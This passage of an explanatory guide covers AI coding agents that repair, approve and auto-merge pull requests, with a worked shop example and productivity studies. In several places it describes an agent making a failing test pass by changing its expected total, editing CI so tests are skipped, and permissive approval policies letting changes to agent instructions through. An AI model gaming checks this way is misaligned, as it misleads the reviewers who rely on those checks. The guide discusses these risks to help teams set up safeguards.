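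Some teams had already built something similar. Anthropic's online course describes custom commands that have Claude go through a pull request's failing checks and unresolved comments, push fixes, and repeat until the pull request needs only the approval of a code owner, someone the repository lists as responsible for part of the code.

### The /ship command

A programmer whose organisation hasn't turned on Claude Ship can use `/ship` in a Claude Code session. According to Osmani, the command works through these steps:

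1. It commits the pending changes, creating a branch if necessary. Claude Code announces this first, and the user can press Esc to stop it.
2. It pushes the branch and opens a pull request in the user's name.
3. It runs `/code-review`, unless Code Review has already examined the commit, and fixes the findings that Claude considers valid.
4. It watches the pull request for up to seven days and works on failing checks, conflicts and comments. It stops earlier if somebody merges or closes the pull request.

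In its first step, `/ship` includes every changed or new file that Git doesn't ignore, even if it is unrelated to the task. If the programmer has saved a list of test customers in the shop's folder, that list could end up on GitHub with the discount code. Before using `/ship`, Osmani recommends running `git status`, which lists the changed files.

`/ship` doesn't commit changes to files whose names suggest they contain secrets, or to files that set rules for the project, such as `CLAUDE.md`, `REVIEW.md` and anything in the `.claude` or `.github` folders. A programmer who has just added the rounding rule to `REVIEW.md` has to commit it by hand. The restriction makes the command less likely to publish a password or a change to the project's checks by accident. But it recognises secrets by the file's name, so it could still commit a password in an ordinary code file.

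In a public repository, `/ship` doesn't commit pending changes, so the programmer has to commit them before running it. If the pull request already exists, `/ship` leaves any pending changes out of it.

While watching a pull request, Claude reads comments from the user, people who can write to the repository, and the Claude GitHub App. Typing `/ship +my-lint-bot` adds another bot, whose comments Claude treats as claims to check against the code. `/ship stop` ends the watch. For a pull request already open, the user can type `/steward` instead of `/ship`.

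Both commands run in the user's own session. The watch can last up to seven days, but if the session is on a laptop, it presumably can't make progress while the laptop is asleep.

| Tool | Where it works | Who starts it | What it works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-fix, local | The user's computer | The user, for a pull request | Failing checks, comments by permitted authors |
| Auto-fix, cloud | A cloud session | The user, for a pull request | Failing checks and comments; conflicts only on request |
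| `/ship` | The user's session | The user, usually before there is a pull request | Its own review findings, failing checks, conflicts, comments |
| PR Steward | The cloud | The team's settings or a developer's comment | Failing checks, conflicts, review feedback |

### OpenAI's equivalent for Codex

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also look after a pull request, in a mode called "Watch and fix". OpenAI's public code for Codex includes a skill for similar work, *Codex babysit-pr*, which repeatedly checks the comments, the CI results and whether the pull request can merge. It continues until the pull request is merged or closed, or until it needs the user's help. If a failure looks flaky, it reruns the check up to three times, and it edits the code only for problems that come from the branch itself. This order is sensible, but it depends on Codex recognising which failures are flaky. Codex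 can also schedule its own work and wake up to continue a task over days or weeks, and OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* lists getting open pull requests merged as one use. For teams that don't want an agent to push to the original branch, OpenAI describes running Codex inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automatic jobs, so that a failed CI job leads to a separate pull request with the proposed fix. That adds a step for the team, but the repair gets its own diff, where a change such as a test going from $25.37 to $25.38 is much easier to see.

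## Merging automatically when the conditions are met

Claude has fixed the shop's rounding, and the check that caught the extra cent now passes. If the programmer has turned on "Merge when ready", the discount code may go into the main branch without anyone pressing another button. Whether it does depends on the team's GitHub rules, which may be looser than the programmer assumes.

### GitHub does the merging

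Anthropic wrote in its February announcement that Claude would "attempt to merge PRs once all checks pass". Anthropic says that "Merge when ready" in the current desktop app turns on GitHub's auto-merge feature. GitHub then merges the pull request itself, so the merge should go ahead even if the user's laptop is asleep. The February version needed the same GitHub setting, so it may have worked the same way.

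GitHub merges the pull request once all *required* reviews and checks have passed, according to its guide *Automatically merging a pull request*. Administrators choose the required checks in the repository's branch protection rules. Other checks still run, but their failure doesn't block the merge.

According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a skipped or neutral result also satisfies a required check. If Claude edits the CI settings so that GitHub skips the pricing tests, the pull request can merge as if they had passed.

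A team can also require approvals. In a local session, Claude opens pull requests under the user's account, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own, so someone else has to approve them. If the team also requires reviews from code owners, GitHub won't merge a pull request that affects an owner's code until that owner approves it.

In a local session, the desktop app requests a squash merge unless the branch has a merge queue. A merge queue protects against changes that work separately but not together by running the required checks on the combined code before merging. Suppose a colleague's pull request renames `basket.prices` while the discount code in yours still uses the old name. The two pull requests edit different files, so Git reports no conflict, and each passes its own tests, but together they break the basket. With a merge queue, the second pull request fails the checks and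 isn't merged.

GitHub offers auto-merge only on pull requests that can't merge yet, for example because a required check is still running, according to GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*. In a repository without required checks or similar rules, there is nothing to wait for. Auto-merge in private repositories also requires a paid GitHub plan. The app's auto-merge switch doesn't work in SSH and WSL sessions, but the user can turn on auto-merge on GitHub's website.

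### A failed refund test that doesn't stop the merge

Suppose five checks run on the shop's pull request, and the team has made two of them required:

| Check | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Yes | Passed |
| Pricing tests | Yes | Passed |
| Formatting | No | Passed |
| Search tests | No | Passed |
| Refund test | No | Failed |

The refund test simulates a customer who buys three items for $25.37 with the discount code SAVE15, then returns them. The refund should be $25.37, but it comes to $29.85 because the refund code still uses the full price. A customer could make $4.48 by returning the order.

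The change merges anyway, because both required checks have passed and the team requires no approvals. GitHub doesn't wait for the refund test to finish. If the required checks take four minutes and the refund test takes nine, the discount code reaches the main branch five minutes before the failure appears. Auto-fix can't prevent this because it has no failure to fix until after the merge.

Some settings would have stopped the merge, and others that sound useful would not:

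| Setting | Would it have kept the bug out? |
|---|---|
| The refund test as a required check | Yes, until the test passes |
| One required approval | Only if the reviewer notices the bug or waits for the refund test |
| A code owner for the pricing code | The same, though this person is more likely to think of refunds |
| A code owner for the refund code | No, because the pull request doesn't change that code |
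| A merge queue | No, because it waits only for the required checks |
| "Merge when ready" turned off | Only if the person who merges looks at the optional checks |

An approval can also be out of date. Suppose a colleague approves the discount code, then a test fails and auto-fix makes it pass by changing the expected total from $25.37 to $25.38. GitHub then merges a change the colleague never saw. GitHub turns off auto-merge when somebody without write access pushes to the branch, but Claude pushes with the user's access, so auto-merge stays on. The team needs the setting "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed", which makes the colleague review the code again.

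### Do maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether maintainers would merge AI-written code that passes automatic tests. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems from open-source projects and are graded by automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. To correct for strict or inconsistent maintainers, METR also had them review human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

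Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the original problem. A required test could have caught some of these faults, but it would not have caught working code that is hard to maintain. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a programmer could have answered the maintainers' comments and tried again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

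*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older study, examined 567 real pull requests that programmers had made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those were merged without further changes. This result is much better than METR's, but the studies measure different things. In this one, programmers had chosen which work to submit and could correct it during review. The figures come from an early version of Claude Code, so they are mainly of historical interest.

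Neither study measures how many changes caused problems after merging. A maintainer could easily approve the discount code and discover the refund bug a week later. Still, METR's result is a good reason to require a person's approval where code quality matters, even if the tests are thorough.

### What to set up before turning on the switch

Most of the work is in deciding the rules, and it is safest to do that first:

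1. **Choose the required checks.** For each check, ask whether the team would want to merge if it failed. If not, make it required. Repair flaky tests first, because a required one will also block good changes. Then open a trial pull request with a deliberate error and confirm that GitHub refuses to merge it.
2. **Choose the paths that need a person.** For the shop, these would include the code for prices, refunds and logins. Tests, the `.github` folder and `CLAUDE.md` belong on the list too, since a change there can weaken the checks or alter how Claude works. In its online course, Anthropic calls for branch protection that requires a code owner's approval, and leaves it to people to judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.
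3. **Decide who can undo a merge.** After a squash merge, one revert removes the whole discount feature. GitHub's "Revert" button opens a new pull request, which has to meet the same rules as any other. If only one person can approve pricing changes and that person is on a flight, the faulty version stays on the main branch. Reverting the code also doesn't recover the $4.48 from customers who have already had their refund.
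4. **Turn on auto-merge.** An administrator allows it in the repository's settings, and the programmer then selects "Merge when ready" for a single pull request. A correction to the help page is a better first trial than the discount code.

The third step matters most in teams where every merge to the main branch starts a deployment. There, a programmer who selects "Merge when ready" at six in the evening has also agreed to a release at an unknown time that night. The team can avoid unattended releases by turning on the switch only while somebody is available to deal with problems.

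### Save untracked files before the merge

Automatic merging also makes it easier to lose untracked files in a session's worktree. If the user has turned on automatic archiving, the desktop app can delete these files without asking when the pull request merges or closes.

Suppose Claude opens the discount pull request, and the programmer then saves `refund-cases.csv`, a list of refund cases to test, in the worktree. When the last required check passes, GitHub merges the pull request, and the app archives the session and deletes the list. If the programmer had merged manually, they would at least have known when to check the worktree for files they still needed.

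Running `git status` before turning on "Merge when ready" shows any untracked files. The programmer can commit them, move them out of the worktree, or leave automatic archiving off. According to Anthropic, automatic archiving doesn't apply to cloud sessions or sessions that are still running.

### Using Code Review's findings to block a merge

Code Review might well notice the refund bug, since its agents also read code outside the diff. But its check always ends with a neutral result, which GitHub accepts for a required check. If the team makes "Claude Code Review" required, GitHub waits for the review to finish and then merges, even if the review found bugs or crashed.

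To block the merge, the team has to add a check of its own. As Anthropic explained in August, the details of each review end with a line that a program can read, which contains the number of findings at each level:

```json
{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 0}
```

Here `normal` means Important. The team writes a small CI job that waits for the review, reads this line, and fails if `normal` is above zero, then makes the job a required check. The job should also fail if the line is missing, so that a crashed review doesn't let the change through.

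GitHub attaches each review to a specific commit. If Code Review runs only once, when the pull request opens, the next push creates a commit that has no review. The team must therefore either run a review after every push, which costs more, or request one manually before merging.

The job also makes false alarms more disruptive, because a programmer who could otherwise ignore the mistaken warning about two customers sharing a basket now can't merge. Somebody has to be able to overrule a finding, preferably someone other than the programmer who wants to merge. It also makes sense to let only Important findings block a merge, or a badly named variable could hold up an urgent repair.

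### How Claude Approvals works

Claude Approvals, the agent in Claude Ship that applies a team's approval rules, is still in beta. It reads a policy file in the repository, works out who still has to approve a pull request, and reports the result as a check on GitHub. Claude also posts an approving review if the policy allows it.

A policy for the shop could look like this:

```yaml
# .claude/approvals.yml
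version: 1
mode: observe
rules:
  - purpose: "Prices and refunds need two people."
    paths: ["api/pricing/**", "api/refunds/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
  - purpose: "Claude may approve help pages."
    paths: ["help/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 1 }
    advisory: [claude/code_review]
```

`seats` is the number of people a change needs, and the author can be one of them. A change to the discount code therefore needs one person besides its author. If the same pull request also edits a help page, the stricter rule applies. Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, so a pull request can't loosen the rules that apply to it.

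Rules can also have conditions. A condition can use facts, such as the number of changed lines, the author, or the target branch, or a classifier's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. It can't use CI results, so the refund test still has to be a separate required check.

In observe mode, Claude reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. Anthropic advises teams to start there, enforce the policy once Claude's decisions match their reviewers', and then make the check required. Requiring the check in observe mode would block nothing, because it usually ends as neutral.

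In *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a post on a Taiwanese developer forum, ryanvale (2026) points out that adding a policy can stop automatic code reviews, even in observe mode. This happens when the policy covers every file in a pull request and the matching rules don't mention Code Review. The `advisory` lines in the example keep the reviews running. A team that left them out could get fewer reviews during its trial month than before.

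### How a change can merge with only its author involved

Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the documentation for the feature, lists several ways in which a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

- The team hasn't made the Claude Approvals check required on GitHub, so the check can't block anything.
- The policy asks for one person, and the author counts as that person. If it asks for none, a pull request by a bot can merge without anyone having looked.
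- A GitHub rule requires one approval, and Claude's approval counts.
- Claude approves a change that nothing has reviewed, because a rule that allows Claude to approve doesn't start a code review.

These can easily occur together. Suppose the shop already required one approval on GitHub when it adopted Claude Approvals, and its new policy lets Claude approve whenever Code Review passes. Claude writes the discount code and opens the pull request under the programmer's name. Code Review misses the refund bug, Claude approves, the two required checks pass, and GitHub merges the pull request. The only person involved is the programmer, who is listed as the author and may not have read the code. The team may still think its old rule guarantees that a colleague looks at the code.

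In *Claude Approvals*, the developer Mawer (2026) objects for this reason to one of Anthropic's starter policies, which requires only one person, who can be the author, once Code Review has passed. Mawer found that in a real repository, almost every change to a dependency, a CI workflow or an agent's instructions could then merge without a second person.

Approvals always requires human review when a pull request changes the policy or a few other files, including `CODEOWNERS` and the main `REVIEW.md`. But Mawer notes that `CLAUDE.md` and the `.github` folder are not among them. Under a permissive policy, a pull request could add an instruction to `CLAUDE.md` to round each item, or remove the refund test from CI, and still get Claude's approval.

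Anthropic acknowledges that text written by the pull request's author can also influence a classifier's answer. Someone who describes a pricing change as "routine cleanup, no effect on customers" may get a lower risk rating than the code deserves. For important paths, Anthropic recommends a rule that requires human review and doesn't use a classifier.

In the launch article, Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". Kobie (2026) put that warning in the headline of *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The warning applies to all of Claude Ship, but a missed problem matters more when the same system also approves the change.

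GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, has also been able to approve pull requests since September. Approval is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't count towards the merge requirements. A team can therefore compare Copilot's judgement with its own reviewers' for a few weeks before letting Copilot approve anything, much as in observe mode.

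### Approval by policy or by a person

The case for approval by policy is that if a team's agents open 60 pull requests a day and every one needs an approval, reviewers will approve many of them without reading carefully. The experiment with permission prompts showed how badly this can go, although approving a command is a different task from reviewing code. If Claude approves the corrections to help pages, people have more time to review the discount code. Mawer accepts this argument and adds that writing the policy makes a team discuss who should review which changes. Many teams have never discussed this and have a single rule, "1 approval".

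Rules are also consistent. A tired reviewer may approve a pricing change on Friday afternoon that they would have questioned on Monday, but a rule that requires two people for `api/pricing` applies on both days.

The opposing argument is that an approval, besides being a check for bugs, identifies a person who has accepted the change and can explain why. When customers start making money on refunds, somebody has to know whether the shop ever meant to allow discounts on returned goods, decide whether to ask for the money back, and make sure it doesn't happen again. Claude can describe its reasoning, but it can't take on those duties. The person who wrote the policy is responsible in a sense, but they approved a category of changes months earlier and may never have heard of this one.

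A required approval doesn't guarantee that anyone takes responsibility for a change. A colleague who approves the discount code after ten seconds has barely reviewed it. The requirement is most useful when that colleague receives few enough changes to read them properly, which is an argument for automating the trivial ones.

As a compromise, Mawer proposes letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. Somebody loses a few minutes if a classifier wrongly decides that a help page concerns security, but the shop may lose money on every order if it wrongly treats a pricing change as routine. Mawer would therefore let Claude approve changes only on narrow, low-risk paths, using facts about the change instead of a model's judgement. A person other than the author would still approve changes to code, dependencies, CI settings and agents' instructions.

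This gives up much of the time that Claude Approvals could save, since most pull requests change code. A team with thorough tests and quick reverts could reasonably allow more, such as small changes to the layout of the search page. The deciding factor should be how much damage a mistake could do before somebody undoes it. A spelling mistake on a help page does almost none, and the team can fix it in minutes. The refund bug costs $4.48 each time a customer returns such an order, and reverting the merge doesn't recover that money.

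## Judging whether automation helps a team

Auto-fix makes a team better off only if its repairs save more time than people spend checking them and cleaning up after the wrong ones. A team that turns it on will soon see failed checks pass without anyone touching them, but to judge whether it saves time overall, the team needs figures from before and after the change.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
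|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to merge | The median, plus the slowest one in 20 | A run of small, easy pull requests |
| Share of pull requests reverted | Reverts within 30 days of the merge, divided by all merges | Fixing a fault with a new pull request instead of a revert |
| Defects that reach users | By severity, and by the month of the faulty change | Old bugs that users report only now |
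| Reviewer time | Minutes spent reading, answering Claude's questions and correcting its repairs | Short reviews that nobody notes down |
| Cost | Usage charges, paid reviews and extra CI runs | Free credits in the first month |

GitHub records when pull requests open and merge, so the team can calculate those figures for past months later. It doesn't record how long a colleague spent reading a diff, so reviewers need to start noting this a few weeks before the switch to give the team a baseline. A rough estimate in minutes after each review is enough.

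The median is a better guide to merge times than the average. If nine pull requests take two hours each and a tenth waits ten days for an answer from the shop's owner, the average is almost 26 hours, but the median is two. The slowest pull requests still matter, so they are worth examining separately.

According to Wang, the Claude Code team tries to reduce the number of human approvals and comments on each pull request and the time it waits for a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Reverts and incidents must not increase, because people would then spend the time saved repairing bad code. Other teams can adopt this limit on reverts and incidents without adopting the one-person goal, under which often no colleague looks at the change.

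### Why the number of merged pull requests misleads

Suppose the discount code merges with the refund bug still in it. The team reverts it the next day and merges a corrected version two days later. The feature has then taken three merged pull requests instead of the one it would have taken without the bug.

The pull request count also depends on how people divide their work. If a programmer proposes the discount box and the calculation separately instead of together, the count doubles. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in the company's own customer data, developers with AI assistants merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, and their organisations' delivery figures stayed flat. Faros sells tools for measuring engineering teams, so it has an interest in the subject, but the gap between the two percentages is a good reason to count finished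 tasks as well.

Some companies defend counting merged pull requests. The software company Fin writes in *2×* that it divides the number of merged pull requests by the number of people in research and development. It admits that this is easy to criticise, but regards each merge as a small improvement to the product and tries to raise the number without lowering quality. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* calls pull requests an "incomplete measure" that closely follows what engineering teams care about.

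Counting pull requests is reasonable as long as each one represents roughly the same amount of work from month to month. An agent that opens, fixes and merges pull requests is likely to change that amount, so the count is least reliable in the months the team wants to compare.

### Anthropic's figures for its own teams

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year. The announcement doesn't define code output. If it means lines of code, writing the same function in more lines would count as higher output. Anthropic cited the increase to explain that it had built Code Review because people could no longer keep up with reading all the code.

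The better-known figures are Wang's for the Claude Code team. The team's merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%. Anthropic repeated both figures in the Code Review paragraph of the Claude Ship launch article, where it also reminded readers that Claude's review is "one layer of a broader process". News sites and blogs have repeated them too, but the only source is an October post on Anthropic's developer blog.

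The share of merges that get reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. If a team goes from 1,000 merges with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, the share falls by 40%, but the number of reverts rises from 50 to 60. Wang's post gives no absolute numbers for the Claude Code team, so its number of reverts could have risen or fallen.

Smaller pull requests could produce the same pattern without any improvement. For example, a team that merges 100 pull requests and reverts five has a revert rate of 5%. If its programmers split each pull request in two and the faults stay in five of the halves, the team merges 200 and reverts only 2.5% of them. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but the published figures don't rule it out.

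Several other things could have affected the results over those months:

- **More safeguards.** Code Review is one step among many in Wang's description. A classifier, for example, decides whether a change needs approval from nobody, one person or two.
- **Feature flags.** These are switches that turn a feature off without removing its code. If the team turns off a faulty feature this way, it may not need to revert the pull request, and the share reverted falls although the fault was real.
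- **A different mix of work.** In July, Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reported that Claude Tag was landing 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Requests made in Slack may well be smaller than those a programmer plans at a desk.
- **Less time to find faults.** A change merged in late September had been in use for about three weeks when the post appeared, and one from June for more than three months. Unless the team counted reverts within a fixed period, the later months look better than they are.

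The choice of AI model can also make a large difference. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. A team that switches models in the same month it turns on auto-fix could easily credit auto-fix for gains that came from the new model.

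The figures are still encouraging. If the safeguards had failed badly, a team that doubled its merges in three months would probably have reverted a larger share of them. This is evidence for the process as a whole, including the fast ways of undoing a change, but only weak evidence for any one part. A team that wants to know which part helps should follow Anthropic's advice to add one agent at a time, starting with one repository, and should keep its tests and release process unchanged while it does so.

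### METR's experiments with experienced developers

An experiment can separate the effect of AI from other changes by randomly deciding when people may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind by METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

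Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before the experiment, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards, they believed it had saved 20%.

Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is not good evidence of how Claude Code performs in late 2026. The developers' misjudgement still matters, because many teams would evaluate auto-fix by asking people whether it saves them time. Survey results can also change a lot in a short time. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools did not get worse in that year, so perhaps developers had got used to them or had begun to count the time they spent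 correcting the results.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results appeared in February 2026 in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
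| Ten developers from the original study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these figures suggest, because many people no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

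A team that tests auto-fix can have the same problem. If programmers turn it on for failures that look easy, those pull requests will merge sooner with or without Claude's help. The shop's team could avoid this by turning on auto-fix only for even-numbered pull requests. Both groups would then have the same tests, AI model and reviewers. At 30 failures a month, each group would have about 45 after three months. That could be enough to notice a large difference in the time to merge, but not in how often a rare, serious bug gets through.

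### What DORA found about speed and stability

METR timed individual tasks, while DORA, a research programme at Google, studies how whole teams deliver software. Its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Throughput, or how much a team delivers and how quickly, was higher where people used more AI, though it had been lower the year before. Instability, which covers failed releases and the work of repairing them, was higher in both years. DORA concluded that teams had adapted to working faster, but that the systems meant to keep fast work safe had not caught up.

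These are associations in what people reported about their own work. DORA estimated how two people's answers would differ if they had similar traits, workplaces and processes but used AI to different degrees (RedMonk, 2025). This is more careful than comparing raw averages, but the teams that adopt AI fastest may also take more risks in general, and no survey can adjust for every such difference.

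In May 2026, DORA published another report, on the return on investment from AI. It describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months, before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). A team that judges auto-fix after four weeks may therefore give up too early.

The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) cites two more alarming figures from the same report, a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. Both could describe the same teams only if those teams merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before, which would contradict the gain in speed. The figures probably come from different groups, and neither is much use as a forecast. The post also mentions that in DORA's model the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. With that increase, a team that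 also doubled its changes from 100 to 200 a month would go from five failures a month to 12.

Newer data from the CI company CircleCI shows almost the opposite. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, from its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), summarises more than 22 million runs of automatic checks from August 2026. Main branches passed their checks more often than earlier in the year, and teams repaired broken ones sooner, yet most teams weren't delivering any faster. They had started more work than they could review and integrate. The number of branch workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40% since the first quarter.

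DORA and CircleCI disagree partly because they measured different things. A main branch can pass every check and still refund customers $4.48 too much. DORA's survey respondents would notice that error, but it would not appear in CircleCI's data. DORA's surveys are also a year older. Both sources suggest that checking and integrating changes now limits many teams more than writing them does.

Individual companies fall somewhere in between. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and that incidents grew roughly in proportion. Each change was about as risky as before, but customers had more than twice as many incidents. At Trellis (2026), output grew by 55% and review comments by only 19%. This could mean a lighter burden on reviewers, as the team believes, or less careful reading. The team would need its defect figures to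 tell which.

### A month of auto-fix in minutes

A team can combine its own figures in a simple calculation. In this invented example, 30 of the shop's pull requests fail their checks in one month. Claude repairs 18 correctly, hands 9 back to the programmer, and makes 3 pass with a wrong repair, such as changing a test to expect $25.38.

Each correct repair saves the programmer 20 minutes, or 360 minutes in total. The nine that Claude hands back save no time, because the programmer does them as before. Each wrong repair that reaches the main branch takes 240 minutes to find, undo and fix. Reading all 30 changes before the merge takes 120 minutes.

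- **Nobody reads the changes.** All three wrong repairs merge and cost 720 minutes. The team loses 360 minutes.
- **Reading catches two of the three.** The third costs 240 minutes and the reading 120, which uses up exactly the 360 minutes saved. The team breaks even.
- **Reading catches all three.** The team pays only for the reading and gains 240 minutes.

One wrong repair that gets through cancels the time saved by 12 correct ones. The next table shows the minutes gained or lost when each assumption changes on its own.

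| Assumption | No reading | Reading catches two | Reading catches all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −360 | 0 | +240 |
| A correct repair saves 10 minutes | −540 | −180 | +60 |
| A correct repair saves 40 minutes | 0 | +360 | +600 |
| Reading takes 240 minutes | −360 | −120 | +120 |
| A wrong merge costs 1 hour | +180 | +180 | +240 |
| A wrong merge costs 16 hours | −2,520 | −720 | +240 |

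The time lost to a wrong merge matters most, unless reading catches every error. It also has the widest realistic range. A programmer can guess fairly well how long a failed check takes to repair, but a wrong merge might mean a misplaced button or a day and a half of correcting customers' orders. With the original numbers, reading that catches two errors is worth the effort if a wrong merge wastes more than one hour. Reading is probably not worth the effort for changes to help pages, but it almost certainly is for changes to prices and refunds.

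Wrong repairs are harder to count because they pass the checks. The team can estimate the number by having somebody reread a random sample of repairs a few weeks later. A different AI model can also help. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes a log in which a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed. This is one programmer's log, and if paddo asked for a second review mainly when a change looked risky, the rate for ordinary changes would be lower.

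One month is also too short to judge by. If 10% of repairs are wrong in the long run, a month with 30 failures will have three wrong repairs on average, but more than a third of such months will have at most one or at least five. A team could therefore go from one wrong repair in March to five in April without having changed anything.

The calculation leaves out money, including the price of paid reviews, and counts all minutes equally. An interruption during difficult work may set someone back by more than the 20 minutes the repair takes, which favours auto-fix. The calculation also omits the possibility that a customer who overpays may not come back, because it counts only working hours.

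### Tracing an incident to its cause

A rise in incidents after a team adopts an agent doesn't prove that the agent caused it. Honeycomb's incidents rose with the number of changes, and twice as many changes written by people might have had the same effect. For each incident, the team has to find the merge that introduced the fault, then establish who or what wrote the change, who read it, and which safeguard should have stopped it.

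The refund bug got through because its test wasn't required, so the remedy is to require it. If the shop overcharged customers by a cent because Claude had edited the expected total in a test, the remedy would be to assign a code owner to the test files. Recording both as "AI error" would hide the difference, and the team might respond by turning off auto-fix, which had nothing to do with the refund bug.

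A team whose volume of code changes is growing fast may want to strengthen its safeguards before an incident forces it to. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company then reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

### Do developers still understand the code?

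Wang says code review has two purposes, to find problems before release and to build a shared understanding of the code. Agents can do much of the work of finding problems, but if they also do the reading, a programmer may approve a year's worth of changes to the shop without learning where it calculates a refund. Then, when something goes wrong and Claude's explanation is mistaken, nobody on the team can tell.

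This has already gone far at Anthropic. As InfoQ reports, the company says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase.

The evidence on whether this does harm is thin. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about the subject succeeded more often, but that experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. Some understanding therefore seems to help even when the agent writes the code. The study doesn't measure whether people lose that understanding over time. The developers in METR's second experiment had clearly come to depend on AI, and one compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. They may still have understood how to do the work themselves, however.

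Defenders of automatic review can reply that people learned less from human review than critics assume. When Anthropic launched Code Review, its customers reported that many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely, and most of Anthropic's own had received no substantive comments. Even before AI, no one knew every line of a large program. If agents handle the routine faults, people have more time to discuss how the program should work. Wang's team also keeps a person responsible for each change under the rule "You land it, you own it", and the author and the engineer on call watch the change after release.

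The reply is convincing for most details, since few people at the shop need to know how the help page arranges its headings. It is weaker for the rules behind prices and refunds, because an author who doesn't know what the total should be may not notice when the page shows a wrong one. The calculation above also favours reading every change to these rules, so the same hours can serve both purposes.

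Programmers may not notice when their understanding slips, given how badly METR's first group judged their own speed. To check, the team can pick a merged change once a month and ask its author to explain, without Claude's help, what it does and what would break without it. The team can also record how long it takes to find the cause of each incident. If that time keeps rising but the incidents aren't getting harder, people should go back to reading more of the code.
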